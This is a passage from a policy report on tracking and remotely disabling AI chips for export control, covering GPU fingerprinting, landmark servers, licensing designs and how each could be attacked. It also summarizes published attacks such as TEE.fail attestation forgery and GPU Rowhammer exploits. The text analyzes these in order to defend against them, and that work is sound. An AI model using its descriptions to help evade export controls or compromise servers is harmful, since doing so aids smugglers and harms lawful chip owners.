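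The manufacturer must also protect the key it uses to sign the chips' certificates. Someone who stole only that key couldn't install firmware or control any existing chip, but could issue certificates for chips that don't exist and have ordinary computers respond as if they were GPUs. The regulator would then have reason to doubt every certificate from that issuer. Checking certificates against a registry of real chips' public keys would reveal the forgeries.

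Tee and Happel propose identifying chips without stored keys. Manufacturing leaves tiny differences between GPUs, and their test program has a chip's processing units race to update a shared counter. The order in which they finish is the chip's fingerprint. Before sale, the manufacturer would record each chip's fingerprint for many random starting values, called seeds. A landmark would later send the chip one of those seeds and compare the result with the record, so a smuggler couldn't replay an old answer. In a trial on 24 Nvidia H200s, a single run identified the right GPU 98.8 percent of the time, and the better of two runs identified it every time.

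Each run was slow, taking about 2.9 seconds. If that time varied by even one percent, the uncertainty would be 29 milliseconds, or 2,900 kilometers at the speed of light in fiber, which is more than the distance from Singapore to Shenzhen. A smuggler might also run the program faster than the verifier expected and use the time saved to hide a longer journey. Tee and Happel acknowledge both problems. They also haven't ruled out that an adversary could simulate a chip well enough to predict its fingerprint.

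### The landmark servers

A landmark is an ordinary server, so an attacker can break into it over the network or gain physical access to it. Whoever controls it can report false times, which breaks the assumption that the verifier's own clock is reliable. IAPS cites research in which taking over a third of the landmarks moved a chip's estimated position by about 700 kilometers. If the verifier relied on just one nearby landmark, an attacker who controlled it could clear a chip in Shenzhen by reporting a fast reply.

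An attack on a landmark server would mainly harm the regulator, and one success could affect every chip that depends on the server. IAPS thinks a single landmark could cover a major city or subregion in East Asia, which might mean tens of thousands of GPUs. A corrupted landmark could also make lawful chips look suspicious. Because the landmark has the chips' network addresses and an open connection to their agents, an intruder could use it to exploit any flaw in the agent, which could harm the chips' owners too.

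Landmarks near a border give more precise results, but IAPS warns that a hostile state could reach them more easily. Its 2024 requirements include locked racks, malware protection, and servers that can run only the programs a landmark needs. The landmark can do all the timing, so the system doesn't need the chip's clock. The anonymous plan adds sealed areas on the landmarks' processors that can prove their software is unaltered, and a way to combine results that stays accurate if an attacker corrupts some of the landmarks.

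IAPS estimated in 2024 that several dozen servers would be enough, each costing $2,000 to $6,500 a year after setup. Avellar and Grunewald put the cost of the network at $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, which is well above what the IAPS figures imply but still small compared with chipmakers' profits.

An attacker could disrupt location checks without breaking into anything. Shao (2026), in *Chip Wall*, and O'Gara and colleagues both warn that floods of traffic could overwhelm the landmarks. In a system that only reports, the chips would keep working. Most floods last only hours, according to the anonymous plan, so a check could run again later. A longer flood could leave many honest owners unable to show that their chips aren't in China.

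O'Gara and colleagues also describe an attack on calibration. Some schemes have landmarks ping one another to learn how delay relates to distance. An attacker who distorts those measurements, perhaps with an internet provider's help, can make the system consistently misplace chips. A scheme that uses only a strict speed-of-light limit avoids this attack because it needs no calibration.

An attacker could also fake the landmarks. Scott Best of Rambus, which designs chip security hardware, told Semiconductor Engineering that the operator of a private data center can imitate well-known internet servers so that a chip wrongly calculates that it is close to them. This works against a chip that determines its own location, but it doesn't help a smuggler when the regulator's server does the timing. Even then, an outsider could pose as a landmark to collect chips' identities and network addresses,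 so the chip should check the landmark's certificate before it replies.

### The location database

A thief would need to break into the company or agency that holds the location database, or recruit an insider. One successful theft would expose every chip listed, harming the owners. Someone who altered the records could hide diverted chips from the regulator or make a lawful owner look like a smuggler.

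The ping results alone would be of limited use to a spy, because knowing that a chip is within 1,200 kilometers of Singapore doesn't identify a building. The damage would come from the rest of the record: the owner's name, the site's address, the number of chips and the network address. The network address is more useful to a hacker than the chip's approximate location, and under the anonymous plan several landmarks would have it.

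For military computing, the record could show which bases or contractors have large clusters, when they expand, and when chips move. Classified systems usually stay off outside networks and wouldn't answer pings, but their audit reports might go into the same database. Even if they didn't, a defense contractor with 5,000 registered chips and no replies would stand out. For civilian government, the record could show a saboteur the few sites that a small country's public AI services depend on. For companies, it could reveal a competitor's capacity and the location of an unannounced data center.

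IAPS suggests that regulators could use location data to find large groups of chips in one region and roughly estimate the size of the AI model being trained there. Anyone who stole the data could make the same estimate.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's warning about sensitive American systems applies less to the June 2026 amendment than to the 2025 bills, because the amendment excludes chips inside the United States. It remains a serious concern for allied governments and for companies with data centers abroad. Part of the danger already exists. TechSpot reports that Nvidia's fleet dashboard shows the physical locations of GPUs that operators have enrolled. A government record would also cover operators that now share nothing, and would put everyone's chip locations in one place.

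### What tracking adds to a data-center GPU

Burga's claim that location checks add no real attack surface depends on what the owner already runs.

| Part | What data-center GPUs have now | What a report-only location check would add |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware updates | The manufacturer signs them and the chip checks the signature | Another feature to maintain, and less freedom to delay updates |
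| Device key | Chips use one for attestation | A reason for smugglers to extract it |
| Agent | Many operators run management software; Nvidia requires its own from AI cloud providers abroad | A connection that the owner must keep available for checks |
| Landmark servers | Ordinary attestation doesn't need them | New machines for someone to secure, with a connection to each chip's server |
| Location database | Sellers have sales records, and Nvidia has locations for enrolled GPUs | Wider coverage, and possibly a government copy |

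Burga is nearly right about foreign cloud providers that run Fleet Intelligence. Their servers already send attestations to Nvidia, along with far more telemetry than a location check needs, so a bare ping would add little.

For a bank or ministry that lets nothing out of its cluster, a ping requirement would add a software agent, an outside connection and an entry in somebody's database, none of which it had before. The CAIS Action Fund says reusing attestation would introduce "no new hardware vulnerabilities", which is plausible, but the claim doesn't cover flaws in the new software. A mandate would also put the same code on a very large number of machines, so one flaw could affect otherwise unrelated owners.

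A flaw in the agent could be an entry point for an attack that stops a chip, as the Center for Cybersecurity Policy says. The intruder would still have to get from the agent to the server or the firmware, as with any other vulnerable program. A report-only system has no shut-off command to steal.

### Design choices that reduce the risk

The most useful safeguard for owners is to let their own servers start every check. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that BIS could ask exporters or end users to ping the nearest landmark periodically. The server would open an outgoing connection, and the landmark would send its challenge back over it. The owner's firewall could keep blocking all incoming connections, so the server would need no open inbound port, which outsiders could try to connect to. The timing works just as well, because the landmark still measures how long its challenge takes to come back.

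The anonymous plan only partly follows this rule. The chip's server contacts the first landmark, but other landmarks then receive the server's address and connect to it themselves. Firewalls normally block such pings, so owners would have to reconfigure their networks to allow them. A safer version would give the server a list of landmarks and let it contact each one itself.

If owners start the checks, regulators need to set deadlines for them. A chip that passed a check in Singapore in January could be in Shenzhen by March, and nobody would know until it missed its next check. Short, unpredictable deadlines would make the move harder to hide, but they would also cause more false alarms when an honest owner's server is down for repairs.

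The 2024 IAPS report also requires a unique secret key in each chip. A single key shared by all chips of the same model would be easier to manage, but anyone who extracted it from one chip could forge responses from all of them.

Outsiders can look for flaws in published code, such as that of Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence Agent*. Customers also need a way to confirm that the program on their servers was built from that code. Neither check shows what the firmware inside the GPU does.

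The best way to protect a location database is to store less in it. The June amendment requires checking only whether a chip has gone illegally to a destination of concern. For that check, a landmark could sign a statement that the chip replied within, say, 12 milliseconds on a certain date. The owner could keep the statement and show it on request, and the regulator would need records only of chips that failed the check or did not reply. Mark Tehranipoor of the University of Florida described an even more private check to Semiconductor Engineering, in which neighboring machines confirm that they are still together without revealing where they are. A smuggler would have to move the whole group to avoid detection.

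However, collecting less data can make spoofing easier. IAPS argues that a central registry of chips and their expected locations would make large-scale spoofing much harder, because a smuggler would need decoys in the right places. That registry would also be a spy's most valuable target. Regulators can limit the damage from a theft by storing owners' names separately from locations, but a complete registry would still be worth stealing.

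### Checking on the chip or beside it

Baker and colleagues argue that on-chip checking is especially hard to secure because the same chip does the AI work and verifies it. They are discussing how to check what countries do with their AI chips under a treaty, which is a larger task than tracking location. Customers buy these chips for speed, and better security can slow a chip or delay its release. One hardware security expert told them it is "very difficult" to convince manufacturers to accept those drawbacks. Several experts recommended hardware security modules, which are parts of a chip reserved for security and therefore simpler to protect, but Nvidia's GPUs used a broader-purpose processor instead. The only full repair for a hardware flaw may be a new chip. Replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

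Baker and colleagues expect that, without a major effort, on-chip mechanisms will have flaws nobody can repair, "especially for complex or dynamic mechanisms". Their argument is weaker for a ping, because signing a random number is much simpler than recording everything a chip computes. It still applies to the device key, which has to stay secret inside a chip that a possible attacker owns. The 2024 IAPS report similarly calls for "provably secure" software or hardware in the hardest cases, where a state doesn't mind getting caught. Baker and colleagues give little reason to think current AI chips meet that standard.

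Baker and colleagues propose a separate verification device instead. Engineers could keep its design simple and public, and could replace the device without replacing the GPU. Both sides could examine the design, then scan some of the finished devices and take others apart to look for hidden functions. They concede that dedicated security hardware also has a poor record, but they think its problems are easier to fix. They would often keep the devices off the internet, partly so that nobody could send a command to many of them at once.

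A device that answers pings has to be online, but it could have its own network line and no access to the GPU's memory. An intruder who took it over would then not reach the AI models or the customer's data. Scher and Thiergart mention a secondary processor of this general kind, which manufacturers could add beside existing chips.

But the ping would then locate the device, not the GPU. A smuggler could leave the device in Singapore and ship the GPU to Shenzhen. A seal between them would reveal the separation only when an inspector checked it. An electronic link could show that the right GPU was still attached, but the GPU would have to prove its identity with a device key, which a smuggler might extract. Scher and Thiergart also describe an enclosure that would destroy the chip if it detected tampering. That would discourage smugglers, but a false alarm would destroy an honest owner's chip.

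## How a remote shut-off could be attacked

Most proposed shut-offs depend on an outsider who can order a chip to stop, renew its permission to run, confirm its location or decide which chips it may connect to. An attacker who gained that power, or in some designs just blocked the outsider's messages, could stop many chips at once. An enclosure that destroys its chip when someone opens it is an exception, because it needs no message from outside. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates hardware off-switches and remote disablement as needing research and development, a category for plausible ideas without working prototypes.

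### Four ways to stop or limit a chip

In the simplest design, a manufacturer or regulator sends a signed shut-off command directly to a particular chip, which checks the signature and stops running. A smuggler can defeat this by keeping the chip offline. Petrie (2025) rejects direct commands in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a shielded, disconnected chip in an unknown place.

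The alternative is a chip that stops unless it keeps receiving permission to run. Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, a research organization, proposed this design, called offline licensing, in a January 2024 report on hardware-enabled governance mechanisms. A license here is a small signed file that lets one chip do a set amount of work, and is unrelated to the export licenses that BIS grants. The system also needs a meter to count the chip's use and a throttle to restrict the chip when its allowance runs out. According to Ansari, an unlicensed GPU in RAND's scheme would fall to 1 percent of its normal performance.

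Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*, works out a version for existing chips:

1. When the chip starts, it looks in its memory for an unused license.
2. It checks that the license names this chip, has a higher number than any license it has used before, and carries the regulator's signature.
3. It records the license as used and adds the allowance to its meter.
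4. The meter counts down with each clock cycle. At zero, the chip halts and looks for another license.

Petrie's sample license allows 10¹⁵ clock cycles, which is a little under a week of continuous work at 1.7 billion cycles a second, a plausible speed for a data-center GPU. Petrie estimated in 2024 that engineers could build a basic version of the licensing system in three months, and that within a year manufacturers could send a finished version to chips already sold. Two years later, Ansari still listed hardware-enforced licensing among the ideas that need research.

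In the same month as RAND, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published a similar plan. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) proposes a security module on every high-performance data-center AI chip. The module would block the chip from operating unless the chip had valid, up-to-date firmware and, where required, a current operating license. Whoever decides which firmware counts as current could therefore also stop the chip. CNAS expected leading firms to need between 18 months and four years to achieve adequate hardware security. Its follow-up, *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), treated country-level location checks as ready to implement but recommended more research on mechanisms with higher stakes.

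Later proposals mostly try to make licensing harder to evade. Petrie's 2025 design spreads thousands of small "security blocks" across the chip, each controlling an essential operation and requiring its own license. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a separate processor in a tamper-proof enclosure, with open-source designs that anyone could audit. None of this has been implemented in AI chips. Intel has sold a milder form of licensing that unlocks certain features of its processors. Fist (2024) also cites a November 2023 demonstration in which the Future of Life Institute and the startup Mithril Security used an Intel processor's security module to restrict use of an AI model, rather than the chip itself.

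Geofencing adds a location test. O'Gara and colleagues describe two versions. In one, a regulator works out where the chip is and acts on the result, perhaps by withholding a license. In the other, the chip determines its own location and restricts itself.

The last approach limits connections between chips. Under RAND's "fixed set" proposal, a chip could exchange data at high speed only with a preselected group. O'Gara and colleagues also describe an adjustable cap on the size of the group. Training a large model requires fast links among thousands of chips, so a low cap would stop that work while leaving smaller jobs running. Ansari gives on-chip connection limits the lowest of four readiness ratings. He also notes that startups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters over ordinary internet connections. Limits on the network equipment around the chips are closer to being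 ready for use. Scher and Thiergart think small changes to existing technology could isolate groups of, say, 128 chips, if inspectors had access to the site.

### Forged commands, stolen keys and withheld licenses

The damage from a stolen key depends on what its signature permits.

| Design | What a thief could do with the authorizing key | What happens if messages stop | Effect of a false location reading |
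|---|---|---|---|
| Direct command | Shut down any chip that obeys the key | Chips keep running | None, unless someone acts on it |
| Expiring license | Keep smuggled chips running | Chips stop when their allowance runs out | The regulator may refuse to renew |
| Geofence run by a regulator | Approve chips in forbidden places | Chips stop if they need regular approval | A lawful chip stops, or a smuggled one runs |
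| Adjustable connection cap | Raise or lower the cap | The last cap stays in force | None, unless the cap depends on location |

To forge either a direct shut-off command or firmware, an attacker needs the signing key or a flaw in the code that checks signatures, plus a way to reach the chips.

A stolen licensing key mainly harms the regulator. The thief can write unlimited licenses for smuggled chips, but honest owners' licenses remain valid. But Petrie's 2024 numbering rule seems to leave one opening for sabotage. An attacker with the key and access to a victim's server could install a forged license with the highest possible number. The chip would then reject all later genuine licenses. Limiting how much the number can increase from one license to the next would prevent this.

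Chip owners would be worse off if the key were lost than if a thief copied it. Petrie warns that if an attacker destroyed every copy, chips would be permanently disabled. In the 2025 design, manufacturers wire the matching public key into the circuit, so nobody could install a replacement. In the 2024 design, the public key is part of the firmware, so the manufacturer could replace it with an update. That makes recovery easier, but it also lets anyone who steals the manufacturer's signing key remove the licensing system or take it over.

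Using thousands of security blocks involves a similar trade-off. Petrie argues that the blocks reverse defenders' usual disadvantage, because a smuggler has to defeat nearly all of them without damaging the chip. A saboteur would need to break far fewer, since a fault in any part of the chip can spoil the whole computation. Accidental faults would also matter more. If each chip had 10,000 blocks and one block in a million wrongly refused to work, about 1 percent of chips would contain a faulty block. Petrie acknowledges that flaws in the blocks could prevent lawful use, but expects the methods chipmakers use for other components to keep that risk down.

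An insider or a government could shut off chips without stealing anything. An employee of the licensing authority could mark a customer's chips as stolen, and a government could stop renewing licenses. Some proposals intend governments to have this power. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes licensing as a "controllable pause button" that would let governments halt large-scale AI work after the hardware was in use. Under a scheme run by the Commerce Department, a data center in Malaysia would depend on a new American decision every week or so, and its chips would stop in the same way whether the cause was a policy, a clerical error or sabotage. Ansari considers this concentration of power the main objection to remote disablement and expects many countries to find it unacceptable.

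### Systems that keep working and systems that stop

A system "fails open" if it keeps working when a check fails, and "fails closed" if it stops. A direct command fails open, because a chip that receives no command keeps running. A license fails closed, so it works against a smuggler who unplugs the network cable, but an attacker who blocks the license server can also stop honest owners' chips. RAND's 1 percent allowance is only slightly less disruptive, since a job that normally takes a day would take 100 days.

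Longer licenses give owners some protection against outages, but each extra day also lets a stolen chip run a day longer. Petrie suggests making licenses valid for days and using satellite links or hand-carried storage devices to deliver them in an emergency. Owners of air-gapped chips could request licenses by email from another computer. Owners could also keep spare licenses. Because smugglers could do the same, Petrie suggests that regulators require proof that a chip has used its old licenses before issuing more.

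Power failures would cause problems for both of Petrie's designs. In the firmware version, a chip that loses power also loses the unused part of its license. In the 2025 version, every security block starts up with an allowance of zero. A data center recovering from a blackout would need new licenses for all its chips, possibly while its network was still down, unless it used the firmware version and had stored spare licenses.

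### Illustration: a million chips checked weekly

These figures are invented to show the arithmetic. Suppose a million lawful chips each undergo a location check once a week, and 0.1 percent of the checks fail by mistake:

1,000,000 × 0.001 = 1,000 false failures a week

If a failure triggers a report, 1,000 cases a week would need investigating, which could still be a burden. If companies passed every case to the ten additional BIS employees in CBO's estimate, each employee would get 100 a week.

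If each failure triggers a shut-off, 1,000 chips stop, or one in a thousand. A large training job can depend on all its chips at once, and at that rate a job on 10,000 chips would suffer about ten false shut-offs a week. If the failures were independent, the chance of a week without any would be 0.999 to the power of 10,000, or about 1 in 22,000. Operators of large clusters already work around broken chips, so false shut-offs wouldn't necessarily make training impossible, but they would add interruptions. O'Gara and colleagues warn that even rare false alerts could become a serious operational problem in a cluster of thousands of chips.

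Stopping a chip only after two failures in a row would cut wrongly stopped chips from 1,000 a week to about one if failures were independent, but many aren't because chips share landmarks.

Suppose instead that checks fail only when a landmark serving 50,000 chips breaks down, which happens for one week in every 50. Over those 50 weeks, the system makes 50 million checks and 50,000 fail. The average failure rate is still 0.1 percent, or 1,000 checks a week, but all the failures come in the same week and the same region. A second check won't help if the landmark is still down.

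When failures are scattered, most owners can move work to their other chips. In the outage, an owner whose chips all depend on that landmark loses all of them and can't rent replacements from neighbors who depend on it too. Investigators with enough staff for 1,000 cases a week would need almost a year to clear the backlog one chip at a time. An attacker could also choose when the outage happens. Under a report-only rule, the chips would keep running while officials investigated. A second landmark in range would help unless the same attack or faulty update disabled both.

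If a million chips depend on a central license server and their week-long licenses expire evenly through the week, a one-day outage would stop about 143,000 chips, and a seven-day outage would stop them all. If every owner renewed a week early, the seven-day outage would stop none. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy warns that a shut-off could endanger lives where chips support health care, safety products or critical infrastructure and the surrounding systems have no backup. A backup that needs the same license server could also fail.

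### Whether tracking leads to shut-offs

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy argues that lawmakers who start with location checks may well require kill switches later. It cites section 4(b) of the Senate bill and the RAND and CNAS reports as evidence of interest in the idea. The CAIS Action Fund replies that a chip with ping software would keep working normally even if someone moved it to another country. This reply covers only what the software can do today, so it doesn't address what Congress or Commerce will ask for next.

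Location checks and licensing do share some technology.

| Part | Report-only location check | License that can stop a chip |
|---|---|---|
| Chip identity | Needed to show which chip replied | Needed so that one license can't serve many chips |
| Signed firmware that blocks older versions | Protects the check from the owner | Protects the restriction from the owner |
| Registry of chips and owners | Useful | Needed to decide who gets a license |
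| Landmark servers | Needed | Not needed |
| Secure meter and record of used licenses | Not needed | Needed |
| Throttle or halt function | Not needed | Needed |
| Licensing authority with its own key | Not needed | Needed |

Data-center GPUs already have signed firmware, the most important part that location tracking and a remote shut-off share. Petrie's 2024 design could be installed through an ordinary update and doesn't need the chip's location, although a regulator could ask for it on the application form. Manufacturers would therefore still be technically able to add a shut-off if a tracking mandate were blocked. A mandate would make adding one easier by giving the government a registry and getting owners used to regular checks. It would help most with geofencing, which can use the location result directly.

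The remaining work isn't trivial. Public documents suggest that the H100 has the main security features that Petrie's design needs, but they don't show how much secure memory is free for recording used licenses. O'Gara and colleagues say that researchers still need to learn how owners might get around a throttle on current chips.

The best evidence for the critics' prediction comes from advocates of on-chip controls. CNAS suggests operating licenses for when a chip's user refuses legally required verification, which makes the shut-off a way to enforce the check. It adds that once the features are mandatory, "they need not be used immediately." O'Gara and colleagues mention using reliable location checks to find diverted chips and deactivate them. There is also an obvious motive for a shut-off, because reporting that a chip is in Shenzhen does not stop it from running there.

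The critics have good reason to expect pressure for a shut-off, but less reason to treat one as a hidden part of the present proposal. Somebody would have to build the missing parts, and because of the kill-switch clause, officials would probably need authority from outside the Chip Security Act to require them. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy also overstates the CNAS plan when it says that users would have to report processing data to manufacturers. CNAS proposes letting users prove particular facts about their work without revealing sensitive data.

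### The case for licensing and its safeguards

Supporters want licensing because a smuggled chip would be nearly worthless once its allowance ran out, which would remove much of the reason to smuggle it. CNAS argues that this could allow narrower export controls that do less harm to American chipmakers. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, from rebuilding.tech, similarly proposes easier export terms for chips with approved security features, and a delay for features that need years of research. CNAS also sees a security benefit in licenses that force owners to install updates they might otherwise skip. Petrie expects owners to prefer an occasional license to a regulator with remote access to their machines.

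In a critique of the RAND and CNAS plans, Rohlf (2024) doubts that the protection would last, because one flaw in shared code could let attackers unlock every chip cheaply, and the manufacturer would struggle to patch chips in an adversary's hands. Smugglers could then avoid licensing while honest owners still faced the risk of outages.

The best-known safeguard is to divide the licensing power among several authorities. If *k* of *n* authorities must sign each license, a thief needs *k* keys, but any *n* − *k* + 1 authorities can stop renewals by refusing to sign or going offline. Petrie mentions a two-thirds rule. With six authorities, four would have to sign, so a thief would need four keys and any three authorities could block a license. If all six had to sign, one hostile government or one crashed server could stop every chip.

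A direct shut-off command would need four of the six signatories to agree, so any three could block it. The same rule therefore protects owners from political misuse better in a command system than in a licensing system, where a chip stops if too few signatories respond. Ansari reports no prototype of multiparty control over training runs and lists how to handle an unresponsive signatory as an open question.

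Petrie also proposes more conventional safeguards: backup keys in several places, specialized hardware to guard the keys, and different keys for different batches of chips, so that one theft doesn't compromise every batch. Petrie would not let manufacturers decide who gets a license, and would have outside researchers test the system because manufacturers have an interest in keeping costs down. CNAS recommends starting with a public prize for finding vulnerabilities in the security features of today's AI chips.

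## Laboratory attacks on the chip features that tracking relies on

Since 2025, researchers have forged attestations from server processors, taken over computers through the memory on workstation GPUs, and pieced together much of the H100's undocumented security system. None of this work extracted a device key from an Nvidia data-center GPU. The attacks that require physical access to the hardware would mostly help an owner lie to a regulator. Ordinary flaws in Nvidia's drivers and firmware are better evidence that outsiders could harm owners.

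### Forged attestations from server processors

A location check could reuse the attestation system that Nvidia built for confidential computing, which hides a customer's data from the GPU's owner. That system depends on the server's CPU, made by Intel or AMD, which encrypts the customer's data in memory and signs its own attestations.

In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue disclosed an attack on those processors called TEE.fail. They used an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its slot and lets an attacker record the encrypted traffic. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) says a hobbyist could build one for under $1,000 with secondhand parts, tweezers and a simple soldering iron. Earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at about $170,000. On a fully updated fifth-generation Intel Xeon server, the researchers recovered the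 key that vouches for the processor's attestations, which let them sign any claim. They also took signing keys from a program inside a protected virtual machine on an AMD Zen 5 server. The attacker needs physical access and control of the operating system, and a data center's owner has both. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an analysis on an Ethereum research forum, says the attack takes about 15 minutes and that a forged report full of nonsensical values passed at Intel's highest trust level.

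Two earlier attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, worked on older Intel servers. WireTap only observed the memory traffic, according to Intel, while Battering RAM could also change protected data. *TEE Anchor* (2026) traces Battering RAM and TEE.fail to the same cause. The processor always encrypts identical data at the same address the same way, so an observer can recognize repeats, and only new hardware can fix that. Intel (2025) responded that it still considers physical attacks like TEE.fail out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) also calls such attacks out of scope and says AMD plans no fix for that reason.

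In the TEE.fail attack, Chuang and colleagues passed Nvidia's attestation check while running work with no protection by presenting a genuine attestation from a GPU in another computer. They didn't extract a key from a GPU. An account quoted in Schneier's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) therefore overstates the result for Nvidia when it says TEE.fail defeats the latest protections from all three chipmakers.

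Borrowing an attestation would fail against a well-designed ping. If a smuggler moved a GPU from Singapore to Shenzhen, a signature borrowed from another GPU in Singapore would show the wrong identity, and a signature from the smuggled GPU would arrive too late. The attack would work against a cruder check that confirms only that a genuine Nvidia GPU is present, or that relies on the server's processor to report which GPUs are attached. It would also weaken one safeguard in the anonymous implementation plan, in which landmarks use protected areas of their processors to prove that nobody has altered their software. An attacker who could open a landmark's case might forge that proof, so the landmarks would still need locked racks.

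Chuang and colleagues report that some services that relied on these processors now check that the hardware is in a trusted data center, or accept only processors on an approved list. Neither measure helps a regulator who suspects the data center's owner.

An attack on AMD's Milan server processors may be more worrying for location checks than attacks that need an interposer, because it uses only software. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how researchers ran their own code on the processor's built-in security controller, got past weak access controls on its fuses (one-time switches that store permanent secrets), and recovered the root secret behind the chip's attestation keys. With that secret, an attacker can forge the chip's reports. An owner could run such software on every server in a warehouse without opening a case. The experiment didn't involve Nvidia GPUs, but the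 H100 also keeps its device key in fuses behind a security controller.

### How well Nvidia protects the device key

Gu, Valdez and colleagues at IBM Research and Ohio State University reconstructed the H100's confidential-computing system in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), using Nvidia's patents, its published code and experiments on an eight-GPU server. They had to infer a lot because most of the system is closed and Nvidia documents little of it.

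Nvidia burns a unique device key into each chip at the factory, and apparently only one controller inside the chip can read it. The chip combines its fused secret with measurements of its firmware to produce another key, which it uses to sign attestation reports. The customer's software compares the measurements in a report with Nvidia's reference values and checks with an Nvidia service whether any of the certificates has been revoked. Nvidia could revoke the certificate for a key that a smuggler had copied, but only if it knew about the copy.

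Gu and colleagues then tested what a dishonest operator who controls the server's software could do. The driver and GPU encrypted the commands they exchanged but left much of the bookkeeping around those commands readable. An operator could see the status of operations and might be able to reorder, repeat or drop some of them. The team also scanned about 4.2 million positions in the GPU's control registers, which hold its settings, and found 1,042 that still returned data in confidential mode. Nvidia hasn't published what they all do. The researchers reported all their findings to Nvidia.

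None of these leaks exposes the signing key, so an owner couldn't use them to forge a location reply. The closed parts of Nvidia's software are a bigger problem for a regulator. Because of them, researchers with eight H100s and access to the driver's code couldn't determine how well the system protects some of its traffic. A government that built a location check on this attestation system would have to trust Nvidia's claims about some of its security.

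Nvidia also limits what it promises. Its white paper *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) says that confidential computing should resist software attacks and "basic physical attacks", including interposers, but puts "sophisticated physical attacks" and denial of service out of scope. The promise about interposers is partly outside Nvidia's control because it covers the server's main memory. The white paper leaves the protection of that memory to the makers of the server's processor, and Intel and AMD put interposers out of scope.

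The attacks that Nvidia doesn't claim to stop include opening the chip's package to probe its internal connections, according to Gu and colleagues. Excluding these attacks is reasonable when a hospital rents GPUs from a large cloud company, whose staff could take the hardware apart but would gain little and could lose the customer. In a location check, however, the suspected cheat owns the chip and can practice on spares. The regulator would be depending on the device key to withstand the excluded attacks.

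No one knows how hard those attacks would be on a GPU. Tee and Happel warn that attackers could recover a key with ion beams or laser microscopes, but they base this on experiments with other hardware. One experiment used a RISC-V processor core, a type Nvidia also uses for the H100's security controllers. That makes the warning plausible, but it is still an argument from analogy. Gu and colleagues note that modern GPU packaging makes physical probing difficult and likely to ruin the silicon.

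Attacks that risk destroying the chip are less useful for defeating a location check than for stealing secrets. A spy may accept losing a GPU to get the data or keys inside it. A smuggler needs the GPU working in Shenzhen and a copy of its key in Singapore, so a method that recovers the key but destroys the chip is useless for diversion.

### Rowhammer attacks on GPU memory

Rowhammer is an attack in which a program corrupts memory it has no permission to change. The program reads nearby rows of memory cells repeatedly, so fast that charge leaks from the cells next to them and some bits flip. The attacker needs only permission to run an ordinary program on the GPU, which cloud companies sell by the hour, and doesn't need physical access or administrator rights.

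*GPUHammer* (2025) first showed the effect on an Nvidia RTX A6000, a workstation GPU that cloud companies also rent out. The few bits that flipped were enough to make AI models less accurate. In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) used flips on the same type of GPU to give an ordinary user's program access to all of the GPU's memory. The program read secret keys that an Nvidia encryption library had left there, and cut the accuracy of AI models from as much as 80 percent to zero by changing one instruction in Nvidia's math library. It then gained full administrator control of the server by exploiting the driver's trust in data that the GPU can write. The researchers told Nvidia in November 2025. Nvidia replied that it might update its existing notice about Rowhammer, and Google paid the researchers a $600 bounty.

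The main defense Nvidia recommends is error-correcting code (ECC), which stores extra bits so that the memory can repair one flipped bit in a small block and detect two. Owners often leave ECC off because it can slow the GPU by up to 10 percent and uses some of its memory. GPUBreach worked only with ECC off, which was the default at two cloud providers the researchers checked. A few months later, *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) defeated ECC too.

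The table compares their attack with GPUHammer, GPUBreach, GeForge and GDDRHammer, all on the A6000. The flip counts are with ECC off. The IOMMU restricts which parts of the server's memory a GPU can reach.

| Attack | Bit flips per gigabyte | Most serious result | Did ECC stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | 16 | Less accurate AI models | Yes |
| GeForge | 18 | Administrator control of the server, with the IOMMU off | Yes |
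| GPUBreach | 45 | Administrator control, even with the IOMMU on | Yes |
| GDDRHammer | 758 | Administrator control, with the IOMMU off | Yes |
| GPUThor | 114,488 | Administrator control, even with the IOMMU on | No |

With ECC on, GPUThor needed about four days of preparation and then took over the server in less than two minutes. It could also crash the GPU about once an hour, and each crash left it unusable until a reset. The researchers reported the attack to Nvidia on April 29, 2026. Nvidia asked them to keep it secret until August 25, when the company planned to publish a security notice.

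GPUThor caused no bit flips on the tested GPUs that use high-bandwidth memory. The H100 and its successors use that type of memory, so these experiments don't show that Rowhammer works on the chips that matter most to the export rules. That protection may not last, since ECC also looked like a sufficient defense until GPUThor. The number of flips that researchers could cause on an A6000 rose about 7,000-fold between GPUHammer in July 2025 and GPUThor in September 2026. According to *GPUBreach*, Nvidia's own notice suggests that Hopper and Blackwell GPUs may be susceptible.

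These attacks harm lawful owners and their customers, but they offer little to a smuggler, who already has administrator control as the chip's owner. None of them recovered a device key or got a GPU to accept unsigned firmware. Someone who took over a server this way could block its replies to location checks and make an honest owner look suspicious, but couldn't forge its replies from elsewhere. A ping feature wouldn't make Rowhammer easier unless it had a flaw that let an outsider run programs on the GPU.

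### Published flaws in drivers, firmware and management tools

On September 30, 2026, Nvidia disclosed 114 flaws. Security NEXT's *NVIDIA製GPU関連ソフトに脆弱性* (2026) reports that 98 of them were in the GPU driver package, including its firmware and the layer that runs with the operating system's privileges. Nvidia rated 63 of these as high severity. The most severe flaw overall, scored 9.9 out of 10, was in the Linux program that manages virtual GPUs, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *Kritikus Nvidia-frissítés érkezett régebbi GPU-khoz* (2026).

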